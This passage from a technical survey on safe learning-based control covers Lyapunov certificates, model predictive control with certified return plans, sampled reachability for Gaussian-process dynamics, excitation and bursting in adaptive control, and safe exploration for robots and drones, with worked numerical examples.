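Whether a state is safe depends on the policy as well as the model. Suppose the designer limits the motor to half its force to save the battery. With a at its true value of 1.5, the next state is 1.5x − 0.5, which is closer to 0 only if x is below 1. A machine at 1.5 returns to 0 under the original policy but moves further and further from 0 under the weaker one. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm chooses the policy and the safe region together, by searching for the policy that gives the largest c for which every grid state in V(c) passes the test. The controller may take measurements only inside that region, so the choice of policy also determines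 where it can collect new data.

The test has to succeed at every state in the level set, so one badly modelled state can limit the whole region. If the test fails at a single state where v is 4, no level set with c of 4 or more qualifies, however good the model is elsewhere. A different Lyapunov function might have level sets that avoid that state, but Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that suitable functions are generally hard to find. Besides energy, they suggest using the total future cost of running the policy, which falls with each step if every state away from the goal has a positive cost. The method also needs an initial policy that works in some small region around the goal. An engineer can often design one from a rough physical model.

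### Certifying a plan that includes the way back

A Lyapunov certificate suits a machine that should settle at one state better than it suits a race car, which has to keep moving, or a drone that should briefly fly at an unfamiliar speed and then return to a familiar one. The method in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) lets the machine leave the safe set, provided that it can certainly get back.

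Their starting point is model predictive control, in which a computer plans a few steps ahead, applies only the first input of the plan and then plans again from the new state. They assume that the engineer already has a safe set and a backup policy. For a car, the safe set might consist of driving slowly near the centre of the lane, with a simple steering controller as the backup policy. The method then repeats the following steps:

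1. For a candidate plan, compute a set R₁ that contains every state the machine could reach in one step under any dynamics in the confidence set. Then compute a set R₂ that contains every state it could reach from R₁, and continue up to R_T.
2. Accept the plan only if all these sets lie within the state limits, all the inputs lie within their limits, and R_T lies inside the safe set.
3. Apply the first input of the best acceptable plan, measure the new state and start again.
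4. If the computer finds no acceptable plan, apply the next input of the previous plan. When that plan runs out, switch to the backup policy.

The proof of safety is by induction over time. The machine starts in the safe set, where the backup policy can keep it within its limits. From then on, it always has a plan that leads back to the safe set under every dynamics in the confidence set, either a new plan or the rest of an earlier one. The machine therefore always stays within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

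The fallback is needed because the search for a new plan can fail even when the machine is in no danger. The planning problem is hard, so a solver may miss a solution, and the 2018 method does not guarantee that an acceptable new plan exists at every step.

A short plan for returning to the safe set is a poor guide to good performance. A racing driver needs to plan only a second or so of emergency braking to stay safe, but has to look much further ahead to choose a good speed for the next bend. Koller and colleagues therefore have the computer make two plans at once, a long, optimistic one for performance and a short, cautious one that leads back to the safe set. Both plans must begin with the same input.

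Planning for performance first and then applying the nearest safe input is simpler, but it can fail, as a small example in the 2019 paper shows. A machine on the integers can move one step in either direction or stay put, but it may not go below 0. The best reward is at −1 and the second best is at 1. At 0, the performance plan is to move to −1. The nearest permitted action is to stay put, so the machine stays at 0 forever, even though moving to 1 would earn the best reward it can safely get.

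Koller and colleagues tested the return plan in a simulation of a cart that balances a pole while driving along a rail. The goal is close to the end of the rail, and the pole must not hit the floor. They compared their controller with one that planned only for performance and treated the limits as approximate probabilistic constraints. They did 48 runs in each setting. The table gives the average cost over the successful runs in the final round of learning.

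| Steps planned for performance | Failed runs without return plan | Failed runs with return plan | Cost without return plan | Cost with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0 | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0 | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0 | 153 | 163 |

Without a return plan, a planner that looked 5 steps ahead failed to predict many crashes. At 15 steps, it sometimes found no solution and had no backup. With a return plan, the planner had no failures at any setting, and at 15 steps the cost was only about 7 per cent higher.

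The experiment shows that planning the way back is valuable, but it doesn't test the full theory. The experimenters set the multiplier on the error bars to 2 instead of computing it, and they designed the backup policy from the true equations of the cart, which a real user would not have.

### Why the predicted set widens

The return plan works only if the predicted sets stay small enough to fit between the limits. Each step adds a new model error, and the dynamics may also amplify the errors from earlier steps. Suppose the model is wrong by at most e per step, and the dynamics can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of up to L. After T steps, the true state may be as far from the predicted one as

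e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With L = 1.2 and e = 1 centimetre, this comes to 7 centimetres after 5 steps, 26 after 10 and 187 after 20. If the nearest wall is a metre from the planned path, the controller can certify a plan of at most 16 steps. A model ten times as accurate raises that limit to only 29 steps. With either model, the controller cannot certify a 40-step manoeuvre, even if it is safe on the real machine.

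In practice e varies, because as the set spreads it includes states further from the planned path, where the model may be less accurate. The 2018 method computes the dynamics at the centre of each set and adds an allowance for how much they may differ towards its edges. Part of that allowance grows with the square of the set's size. The method then encloses the result in an ellipsoid, which is easy to compute with but includes some states the machine could never reach. The next step starts from this enlarged set.

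Feedback reduces the growth of the error. If the plan is a fixed list of inputs, nothing corrects a deviation from the planned path. Koller and colleagues add a correction to each planned input, proportional to the distance from that path. If this correction lowers L from 1.2 to 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10e, or 10 centimetres in the example, however long the plan is.

Some of the remaining caution comes from crude calculation rather than missing data. Suppose a drone moves by x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), where b is an unknown constant between 0.8 and 1.2. The plan is five steps with u = 1 and then five with u = −1. The drone ends exactly where it began whatever b is, because the outward and return flights have the same length. But a step-by-step calculation that lets b change at each step includes cases such as 6 metres out and 4 metres back, so it gives a range of end positions up to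 2 metres from the start. If the plan must end in the safe set, and that set reaches only half a metre from the start, the controller rejects the plan, even though it is safe for every b in the confidence set and so meets the definition of a certified policy.

### Sampling whole machines

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this waste by drawing many dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process, after conditioning it on the data, and simulating the plan under each. Each simulation uses the same dynamics function from the first step to the last, just as the real machine keeps the same dynamics throughout.

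There must be enough draws that at least one is probably close to the true function. If a single draw has probability p of lying within a tolerance ε of the true function everywhere, then N draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, 73 draws bring this below 0.0005. If p is one in a million, it takes 7.6 million draws. The paper derives a lower limit for p from the data, the kernel and the norm bound B. Unlike some of the sampling methods for estimating error bounds, this one does not assume that the true dynamics are a random draw, but it does depend on a correct B.

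Even the closest sample may differ from the truth by up to ε, so the method surrounds each simulated path with a margin for ε and the noise. The margin grows with each step, as in the formula above, but it starts from ε, which can be much smaller than the full model error.

The paper compares this approach with the 2018 ellipsoids on a simulated car making an emergency lane change, which takes 51 steps, or about three seconds. The ellipsoids grew so large within 14 steps that they were of little use, and after that they became too large for the computer to handle. The sampled sets covered the whole manoeuvre, and with enough samples they stayed inside the track at a confidence level of 99 per cent. They became tighter as the number of samples rose from 200 to 20,000 and then to 20 million. The car was a favourable case, however, because it had almost no noise and, with feedback, its dynamics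 stretched errors by a factor of only 1.0016 per step.

A simulated pendulum needed far fewer samples, with 70 enough for a guarantee of 99.9 per cent, and the controller brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit. One iteration of the planner took about 105 milliseconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card, while the pendulum's time step was 15 milliseconds, so this version was too slow to control a real pendulum at that rate. For the common kernels, the required number of samples also rises very steeply with higher precision (smaller ε).

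Sampling creates a further difficulty when the controller replans, because a plan that was acceptable before the real machine moved may now fail under some of the samples. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by discarding samples that are inconsistent with the machine's behaviour. After each step, their method compares every sample's new predictions with its old ones and drops the sample if they differ by more than noise and the tolerance ε could explain. This check never removes a sample within ε of the truth. The rest of the old plan, extended by one input that keeps the machine in the safe set, is still acceptable for the remaining samples. The controller therefore always has an acceptable plan, provided that it had one at the start and at least one of the original samples was close enough to the truth.

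### Keeping the predicted set bounded

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, keep the step-by-step approach but control the growth better. Before the machine runs, they compute a contraction metric. This is a way of measuring the distance between two states, together with a feedback rule that makes any two paths of the machine draw closer in that measure. A single number s then describes the size of the predicted set around the planned path, and it changes at the rate

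ds/dt = −r·s + G·w + E.

Here w is the model's error bound at the planned state, G converts that error into the chosen measure of distance, and E allows for the worst disturbance. r is the rate at which feedback pulls paths together, minus an allowance for how sharply the unknown part of the dynamics can vary between neighbouring states. If r is positive and w stays constant, s levels off at (G·w + E)/r. If the unknown part varies too sharply, r becomes negative and the set grows without limit again. For some machines, the computation finds no suitable metric.

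The test simulated a drone flying over a hill, where air pushed down by the rotors creates an extra force near the ground. The set predicted by the 2018 method grew exponentially, and the calculation failed after about 1 second. The new set stayed bounded, and the controller could plan 7.5 seconds ahead.

Dubied and colleagues also update the model during the flight. A new measurement shifts the Gaussian process's best guess, and the new error bounds can extend beyond the old ones in places. A plan that was acceptable under the old bounds might then fail, even though the model now has more data. Their controller therefore keeps earlier versions of the model and uses only the range that lies within all their bounds. It can also base its prediction on any blend of the old and new best guesses, so the previous prediction remains available and extra data can't invalidate a workable plan.

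With these updates, the drone reached its target region 6 per cent sooner than with the initial model alone, and its tracking cost was 9 per cent lower. Each iteration of the planner took 89 milliseconds instead of 51. The experimenters set the limits on how sharply the unknown force varies by using the true force, which a real controller would not know. They also set the multiplier on the error bars to 3 by hand. In this simulation, the better prediction method made a larger difference than the new data did. Even without updates, it gave the controller a usable forecast for the whole flight over the hill, while the older method's forecast stayed usable for about a second.

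## What data a safety restriction leaves to learn from

A controller that runs only certified policies collects all its data under those policies. This restriction limits coverage, the range of states and inputs the machine visits. It can also limit excitation, which is variation rich enough, in both inputs and states, to distinguish the unknown parts of the dynamics from one another.

Flight data from a drone can have excitation without coverage, or the reverse. If a pilot flies at walking pace and constantly jiggles the stick, the data have excitation but don't cover fast flight. If a fixed autopilot flies the drone at every speed, the data cover all speeds but lack excitation. The autopilot always gives the same command in the same state, so nobody can tell from the data what a different command would have done.

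Whether too little variation in the data or too narrow a range of speeds does more harm depends on the model. A linear model uses the same few parameters everywhere, so sufficiently varied data from slow flight would determine them for fast flight too, provided the drone really is linear. With a squared-exponential Gaussian process, a measurement reduces uncertainty only within about one length scale, so the drone has to fly fast to learn about fast flight.

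### Why a steady policy hides the dynamics

Take a machine with one state, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and let the policy be u = −K·x. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives

x(t+1) = (a − b·K)·x(t).

The recorded states depend on a and b only through a − b·K. Increasing b by s and a by K·s would leave the recording unchanged, because (a + K·s) − (b + s)·K = a − b·K. Noise that disturbs the state helps the controller estimate a − b·K accurately, but not a and b individually, because the input is still a fixed multiple of the state.

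Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, calls such a change in the dynamics invisible. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information the data contain about a parameter, is zero in the direction of that change. One of Liu's examples, reduced to a single state, has a = 0.6, b = 1 and a cost of 0.82·x² + u² per step, which makes K = 0.3 the best policy. The other two rows of the table are machines that behave the same way under this policy.

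| a | b | Next state under u = −0.3x | Best K for this machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.3x | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.3x | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.3x | 0.36 |

If the real machine is the one in the last row, a controller with K = 0.3 will indefinitely perform worse than it could, and the data it collects will never show this.

The hidden direction also limits which values of K the controller can certify as safe. Suppose the controller has only ever run K = 0.3 and now considers K = 0.4. The next state would be (0.2 − 0.1·s)·x, where b = 1 + s. If b were 20, each step would reverse the state's sign and enlarge it by 70 per cent, and the old data don't rule that out. Without a prior limit on b, the controller can certify only K = 0.3. If the designer knows in advance that b is between 0 and 5, the multiplier lies between −0.2 and 0.3, so K = 0.4 is safe.

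van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, give the general condition for linear machines and noise-free measurements. Write down each recorded state together with the input applied there. With n state components and m inputs, the data identify the dynamics exactly when these combined lists span n + m independent directions. Under a fixed linear policy the state determines the input, so the lists span at most n. That leaves n·m numbers undetermined, a count that *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) also derives, from the Fisher information. For a drone with six state components and two rotor commands, the policy would hide 12 of the 48 numbers in a linear model.

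Data that are too poor to identify a machine can still show that the policy it was already following stabilises it. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example of an unstable machine with two state components. They record three states, (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.25, 1), with an input of −1 at each of the two steps between them. Infinitely many linear machines fit this recording, but the rule u = −x₁ − 0.5·x₂ stabilises all of them, and no other linear rule does. Both recorded inputs match this rule. Van Waarde and colleagues also prove that finding the policy with the lowest cost requires data that are essentially rich enough to identify the machine.

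Prior knowledge can make up for what the data lack. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) notes that the best linear policy provides enough excitation if the designer already knows the effect of the inputs, or if the designer knows everything except that effect and the policy uses all the inputs independently. With one state, knowing b is enough to recover a from a − b·K, and knowing a is enough to recover b unless K is zero.

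Some hidden numbers don't affect the best policy. Liu adds a second state, y, to the machine in the middle row, with y(t+1) = s·(0.3·x(t) + u(t)) plus noise. Under u = −0.3·x the bracket is always zero, so the data contain no information about s. But K = 0.3 is the best policy for every value of s, because departing from it would raise the cost of x and also disturb y. Regret is the total performance lost during learning, compared with the best controller. Liu proves that, for machines close to a known one, the lowest achievable regret grows like the square root of the number of steps if an invisible change would alter the best K. If no invisible change would, logarithmic growth is possible. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies the square root by 10 and the logarithm by 1.5.

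Liu's machines have no safety limits. A limit on y would make s matter again as soon as the controller deviated from u = −0.3·x, for instance to explore.

The obvious solution is to add a small variation e to the input, so that u = −K·x + e. The next state then contains the term b·e, so b can be estimated separately. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent from step to step, and e has a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in b after N steps is about 0.1 / (0.05·√N). That is 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 10,000. If a constraint halves the permitted variation, the experiment must run four times as long for the same accuracy.

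### Bursting

Researchers in adaptive control met this problem decades ago. A controller that adjusts itself during operation can run well, suddenly produce large errors for a short time, and then recover. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) links this behavior, called bursting, to a lack of excitation. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, counts bursting among the failures that justify some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control.

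A machine with two unknown numbers is enough to produce it:

y′(t) + c·y(t) = b·u(t).

For example, y could be the temperature of a room above the outside air and u the power of a heater. Then c is the rate at which heat leaks out, and b is the warming per unit of power. When the thermostat setting stays constant, the temperature and heater power settle, so y′ is zero and y = (b/c)·u. A leaky room with a strong heater can then produce the same data as a well-insulated room with a weak one, because the data determine only the ratio b/c, not b and c separately.

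Suppose the true values are b = c = 1 and the controller's estimates of both have drifted to the same number θ, so their ratio is still correct. The controller is designed to make any deviation from the target decay at rate 2, and it uses its estimates to set the feedback strength to k = (2 − θ)/θ. It adjusts the heater ten times per unit of time.

| Estimate θ | Feedback strength k | Deviation after one adjustment, as a multiple of the old one |
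|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 19 | −0.90 |
| 0.08 | 24 | −1.38 |

The burst then goes through a cycle:

1. The target is constant, the signals settle, and the data determine only b/c.
2. Small disturbances push the two estimates along the line where their ratio is right. The output stays on target, so nobody notices.
3. The feedback becomes too strong for the real machine, and the input and output start to swing.
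4. The swings separate b from c. The estimates return to roughly the true values, the feedback weakens and the oscillation dies out, after which the signals are constant again.

The instability causes swings that supply the missing excitation and correct the model. This correction is useless for a machine with a hard constraint, because the swings may already have broken the limit.

Reducing the disturbance does not remove the danger either. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts in a wide class of estimators, essentially those that find the right parameters when the data are varied and undisturbed. To see how, suppose the output is a signal times an unknown number, plus a disturbance, and the true number is 1. If the signal is 0.01 and the disturbance is 0.02, the output is 0.03, which fits a value of 3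 perfectly, so the estimator settles on 3. When the signal later rises to 1, the prediction is 3 but the output is about 1. A disturbance of 0.002 with a signal of 0.001 leads to the same wrong value and the same large error. Excitation therefore has to be large compared with the disturbance.

The standard condition is called persistent excitation. Let w(t) be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. There must be a window length T and a positive number δ such that, for every starting time t,

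∫ w(τ)·w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δ·I, with the integral running from t to t + T.

The inequality means that if the model has any combination of parameters wrong, the signals in every window are strong enough to produce a visible error. The constant heater fails the test because its power and the room's temperature keep a fixed ratio. A heater whose power varies sinusoidally passes, because the size and delay of the temperature swing provide two measurements to determine the two unknowns. But the signals in w come from inside the feedback loop, and Tsakalis points out that the designer of an adaptive controller often has little influence over them.

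Several remedies offer partial protection. Engineers can vary the target deliberately, which permanently reduces performance. They can use a dead zone, where the estimator ignores errors small enough for the disturbance to explain. This stops the drift when the machine stays the same. Tsakalis proved that it doesn't give this protection when the machine slowly changes, because the change can happen while the signals are small and become detectable only when they grow. Engineers can also confine the estimates to a range that they know contains the truth. In general this doesn't prevent a burst, but it limits the burst's size in proportion to the width of the range. For the heater, keeping θ between 0.5 and 2 would prevent the burst altogether, since k then stays between 0 and 3.

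A controller that certifies its policies keeps the whole confidence set instead of a single estimate. Every pair (b, c) that fits the constant data remains in the set, and the controller may use only feedback that works for all of them. It therefore should not burst as long as its assumptions hold. But the same lack of excitation makes it stagnate, because the set stops shrinking and the controller can never certify a more aggressive policy.

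### Exploring only where there is a way back

Coverage is also difficult because a machine can't leave some states once it has entered them. Most exploration algorithms for reinforcement learning favour states they have rarely visited. Their guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy can take the machine from any state to any other, so it can eventually undo any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical machines break before they have explored much, and a crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly back to its starting point.

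Their alternative is to require only that the machine can return to its home state with high enough probability. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the machine at a random moment, there is a return policy that brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and uncertainty about the dynamics. The requirement is weaker than certification, under which the machine must be able to return under every dynamics in the confidence set, however improbable.

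The definition applies to policies because a state or action can't be called safe by itself. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards. Planning with average dynamics is also not enough to ensure safety. For example, a rover might be at the bottom of a ramp that has a 50% chance of being climbable. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is almost certain to get out. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the rover stays at the bottom forever.

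Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known. The proof starts from 3SAT, a well-known problem in that family, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause names three variables with a value for each, and is true if at least one of them has that value. The proof turns the list into a map on which the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three doors, and a door opens only if its variable has the right value. Since the robot doesn't know the values, it has some chance of getting home exactly when a satisfying choice exists.

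One variable may control doors in many stages, so the uncertainty about different places is correlated. These correlations make planning harder, but they also let a robot learn about a place before it goes there, and Moldovan and Abbeel consider them usually necessary for safe exploration.

The practical algorithm replaces the exact requirement with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. It first finds the best return policy, penalising every move whose outcome is uncertain. Then it looks for the most informative outbound policy whose penalised chance of return is at least δ. Every policy it accepts is δ-safe, but it also rejects some δ-safe policies. In a simple grid world it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

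They tested it on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars for 15,000 steps, with terrain heights taken from satellite data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it could not leave. The second column of the table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of the height map, which measures uncertainty about the terrain heights.

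| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to keep a 98 per cent chance of return, but calculated that chance from the average dynamics, learned just as little. A safety requirement can therefore increase what a machine learns if the alternative is an explorer that ignores the possibility of getting trapped. Among the rovers that did not rely on the average dynamics, though, a stricter requirement reduced learning. The one held to 98 per cent removed about a fifth as much uncertainty as the one held to 70 per cent, but few operators would accept a 30 per cent risk of losing a rover. At 100 per cent, safe exploration was no longer possible on this terrain.

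The certified policies of Prajapat and colleagues also include a way back, but their algorithm chooses among these policies optimistically, picking one that would reach informative states under at least one dynamics model in the confidence set. The real machine either behaves as that model predicts and takes the measurement there, or deviates from the prediction, which is also informative.

### How many steps away from safety

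A return requirement needs a time limit, and the limit affects coverage. Berkenkamp measured this effect in a simulated experiment that Koller and colleagues also report. It used an inverted pendulum half a metre long, with a motor too weak to push it back upright once it leaned beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. The experiment began with 25 data points collected under the backup policy inside the safe set, a region around the upright position. After that, the algorithm could take a measurement only if it had a plan that led back to the safe set within a fixed number of steps, T, under all the dynamics in the confidence set.

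In the first version of the experiment, the algorithm could place the pendulum in any state before each measurement. It chose the state and input with the largest model error bar among those that had an acceptable return plan. Berkenkamp ran this version for each T from 1 to 5 and tracked the information gained about the model's error over 200 measurements.

With T = 1, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, so the measurements clustered around the upright position and the information gain soon levelled off. T = 4 gave the best result, with measurements spread over a much larger region. T = 5 restricted the algorithm at first, although it should allow the pendulum to go further, because the set of states predicted for the fifth step was often too large to fit inside the safe set. The algorithm had to reject such a plan even if the real pendulum would have returned to the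 safe set early.

The best time limit therefore depends on how much the controller already knows. With longer limits, it learned slowly at first but overtook the shorter-limit runs once the model had improved. Berkenkamp expects that the longest limit would eventually do best, given more measurements, and suggests starting with a short limit and lengthening it when the information gain levels off.

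In a second version, the pendulum ran continuously and was never placed in a chosen state, so the algorithm could measure only in states it could reach. T = 4 was again the best choice and T = 5 slightly worse. T = 3 and T = 4 performed about equally well after 50 measurements, but T = 4 was much better by 200. The algorithm also learned considerably more when it planned a separate exploratory path alongside the return path, except with T = 1, where this made no improvement.

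As in the cart-and-pole test, the backup policy came from the machine's true equations and the multiplier on the error bars was 2. With the wider theoretical error bars, the predicted sets would have outgrown the safe set sooner, so the longer time limits would probably have needed more data before they helped.

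## How the safe region and the model grow together

A controller that learns safely repeats the same steps. The data D determine a confidence set F, and the confidence set determines the certified policies Π. The controller then runs one of these policies, which adds new measurements to D. With n counting the rounds, the recursion is

Dₙ → Fₙ → Πₙ → Dₙ₊₁.

If the controller never readmits dynamics that earlier data ruled out, each confidence set lies inside the previous one. A certified policy then stays certified, because it was already safe under all the dynamics that remain. The model and the set of certified policies therefore never get worse. They stop improving when no certified policy can produce data that would shrink the confidence set, which can happen while the set still contains dynamics other than the true ones.

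### Solving the one-number drone

The drone between two walls, which stops at x = b·u + w, is simple enough to follow through every round. The true b is 1, and the designer again starts with a range of 0.5 to 3. In each round, the largest certified command is 0.9 divided by the upper limit on b, so the first command is 0.9/3 = 0.3.

Suppose the room happens to be calm, so that w is zero in every trial. The controller doesn't know this and keeps allowing for a draught of 0.1. The first trial ends at 0.3, which shows that b is at most (0.3 + 0.1)/0.3, or 1.33. The next command can therefore be 0.9/1.33 = 0.675. In general, a trial with command u lowers the upper limit on b to 1 + 0.1/u, and the next command is

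u′ = 0.9 / (1 + 0.1/u).

| Trial | Command | Range of b after the trial | Largest certified command after the trial | Largest possibly safe command after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.667 to 1.333 | 0.675 | 1.350 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.852 to 1.148 | 0.784 | 1.057 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.872 to 1.128 | 0.798 | 1.032 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.875 to 1.125 | just under 0.8 | 1.029 |

The commands approach 0.8, where u′ equals u. They never reach 0.9, the command a designer who knew b would choose. Near 0.8, each trial covers about eight ninths of the remaining distance, so the drone makes almost all its progress in three trials.

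A command of 0.8 takes the drone to 0.8 metres. The two extreme explanations are that b is 1 and the air was still, or that b is 1.125 and a draught of 0.1 pushed the drone back. If b is 1.125, an equally strong draught in the other direction would take the drone to exactly 1 metre, so the controller can't certify any larger command. Repeating the trial in still air gives the same result, so it rules out neither explanation.

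The designer's initial range for b affects only how long this takes. With an upper limit of 30 instead of 3, the commands would be 0.03, 0.208, 0.608, 0.773 and 0.797, still tending to 0.8. The gap between 0.8 and 0.9 comes from the allowance for draughts.

Varied draughts would close that gap. With a draught w, a trial lowers the upper limit on b to 1 + (w + 0.1)/u. If a draught of the full 0.1 pushes the drone back towards the middle, w is −0.1, the limit drops to exactly 1, and the next command can be 0.9. The limit drops this far because it is calculated by assuming the draught held the drone back as much as possible, which is what happened in this trial. A constant draught of 0.1 towards the wall keeps the limit higher, and the commands settle at 0.7.

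If the draughts are independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, the most helpful draught in N trials falls short of −0.1 by 0.2/(N + 1) on average. The certified command is then about 0.88 after nine trials and 0.898 after 99. For the same assumed limit on the draught, the drone eventually learns more in a draughty room than in a calm one.

*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analyses this way of learning, known as set membership estimation, for linear systems with many unknown parameters. It proves that the set of remaining parameter values shrinks to the true ones, assuming that the states and inputs vary enough and that the disturbances are independent and sometimes come arbitrarily close to both ends of their range.

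For common distributions of the disturbance, the set of models consistent with the data provably shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of data points. The usual error bound for least-squares estimation shrinks as 1/√N, because it doesn't use the hard limit on the disturbance. A hundred times more data shrinks the first bound about a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. However, the set-membership bound grows much faster with the number of states and inputs, so it may be weaker for a complicated machine with little data.

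The assumed limit must also be tight. If the designer allows for draughts of 0.1 but they never exceed 0.05, the drone's command can't rise above 0.85, however long it practises. Li and colleagues offer a variant that estimates the limit from data. Their main proof also requires the same limit for every component of the disturbance, which wouldn't suit a drone if gusts push it harder sideways than upwards. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the convergence rates to disturbances bounded by any convex set.

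### A growing region of attraction

The drone's trials always start from the same place, so its safe region is a range of commands. For a machine that runs continuously, the safe region is a set of states, and a larger region can also provide better data. For example, the one-state machine x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) has a motor that can push with a force of at most 1. Its true a is 1.5, which gives a region of attraction from −2 to 2. If a is known only to be between 1.4 and 2, the controller can certify the region from −1 to 1.

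Suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1, but its error happens to be zero each time. A measurement at state x then shows that a is at most 1.5 + 0.1/x. At x = 0.1, this limit is 2.5, which is too loose to be useful. At the edge of the certified region, where x is almost 1, the measurement lowers the upper limit on a to about 1.6, which moves the edge out to 1.67. A measurement at the new edge moves it to 1.79, and the next one to almost 1.80. Each enlargement allows measurements at larger x, which limit a more tightly and so enlarge the region again. The growth stops at 1.8 instead of 2 because of the allowance for sensor error.

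Berkenkamp and colleagues built their 2017 learning algorithm around this kind of growth. It uses their Lyapunov certificate, which requires a quantity v to fall at every step within a region V(c). The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose a policy together with the largest region V(c) in which the certificate holds.
2. List all pairs of a state in V(c) and an input for which the next state is certain to lie in V(c).
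3. Pick the pair for which the model is least certain about the next value of v. Drive the machine to that state, apply the input and measure the result.
4. Update the Gaussian process with the measurement.

The list includes inputs that the policy would never produce. In the one-state machine with a between 1.4 and 2, the policy u = −1.5x applies a force of −0.6 at x = 0.4. Switching the motor off instead would take the state to between 0.56 and 0.8. This is further from the goal but still inside the certified region, so the policy can bring the machine back afterwards. Such departures from the policy supply some of the excitation that a fixed policy lacks.

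*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) still uses the same idea. It combines Lyapunov conditions with a Gaussian process's error bars, so the certified set expands as the error bars shrink, allowing progressively richer exploration.

### Keeping up with an oracle

To show how far their region grows, Berkenkamp and colleagues compare the algorithm with an imaginary oracle. The oracle starts from the same list of safe pairs and must also stay safe. For any pair on its current list, however, it immediately knows the next value of v to within ε. It also knows how steeply the dynamics, the policies and v can vary, and it always finds the best policy. In each round, the oracle does the following:

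1. It uses the slope limits to extend its knowledge from the pairs on its list to neighbouring pairs, and marks every pair for which v is certain to fall.
2. It finds the policy that gives the largest region V(c) using only marked pairs.
3. It adds to its list every pair that is certain to lead back into this region.

The oracle repeats this until its list stops growing. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's measurements never take the machine outside the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm's list contains everything on the oracle's final list, and it never contains anything that an oracle with perfect accuracy would leave out.

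In the drone example, an oracle that knew each b·u only to within 0.1 would follow the same sequence of commands and stop at 0.8, and one that knew them exactly would reach 0.9. An algorithm that matches the oracle may still not find the largest safe region that exists, because the oracle has the same starting region and Lyapunov function.

The theorem's limit on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to 1/ε² and to the number of pairs on the oracle's final list. For a flying drone, whose grid may have a trillion states, the limit is finite but far too large to be a useful forecast. The theorem also assumes that the machine can reach any state in the region to take a measurement, and that it is subject to sensor noise but not to random disturbances.

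The algorithm in the theorem is also impractical, because no computer can find the best combination of policy and region in general. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a simpler version. It improves the policy step by step to reduce its cost, with a penalty for states where v might not fall, and then computes the certified region for the new policy. If the region shrinks, the controller can return to the previous policy. This version keeps the safety guarantee but is no longer certain to match the oracle.

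In a test on a simulated inverted pendulum, the policy was a small neural network. The initial policy was optimal for a model with too little mass and no friction, so it pushed too weakly and had only a small region of attraction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and the policy controlled the pendulum much better. The certified region still lay inside the new policy's true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

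This single simulated example supports the practical version more than the theorem. The experimenters set the multiplier on the error bars to 2, which makes the certificate reliable for each state separately but not for all states together. A pendulum also has only two state components, so a grid of its states is easy to check.

### Why a missed target is still informative

The 2017 algorithm has to drive the machine to a chosen state, which is difficult without exact knowledge of the dynamics. The return plans of Koller and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, but they guarantee only that the machine can return to the safe set, not that it will ever collect enough data. In their 2018 workshop talk, Berkenkamp and colleagues also noted that the size of the safe set limits exploration, since every such plan has to end there.

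SageDynX, Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm for learning dynamics online, also provides a guarantee about learning. It runs a certified policy that, under at least one of the dynamics in the confidence set, is predicted to pass through a point where the model's error bound is wide, though the machine may never reach that point.

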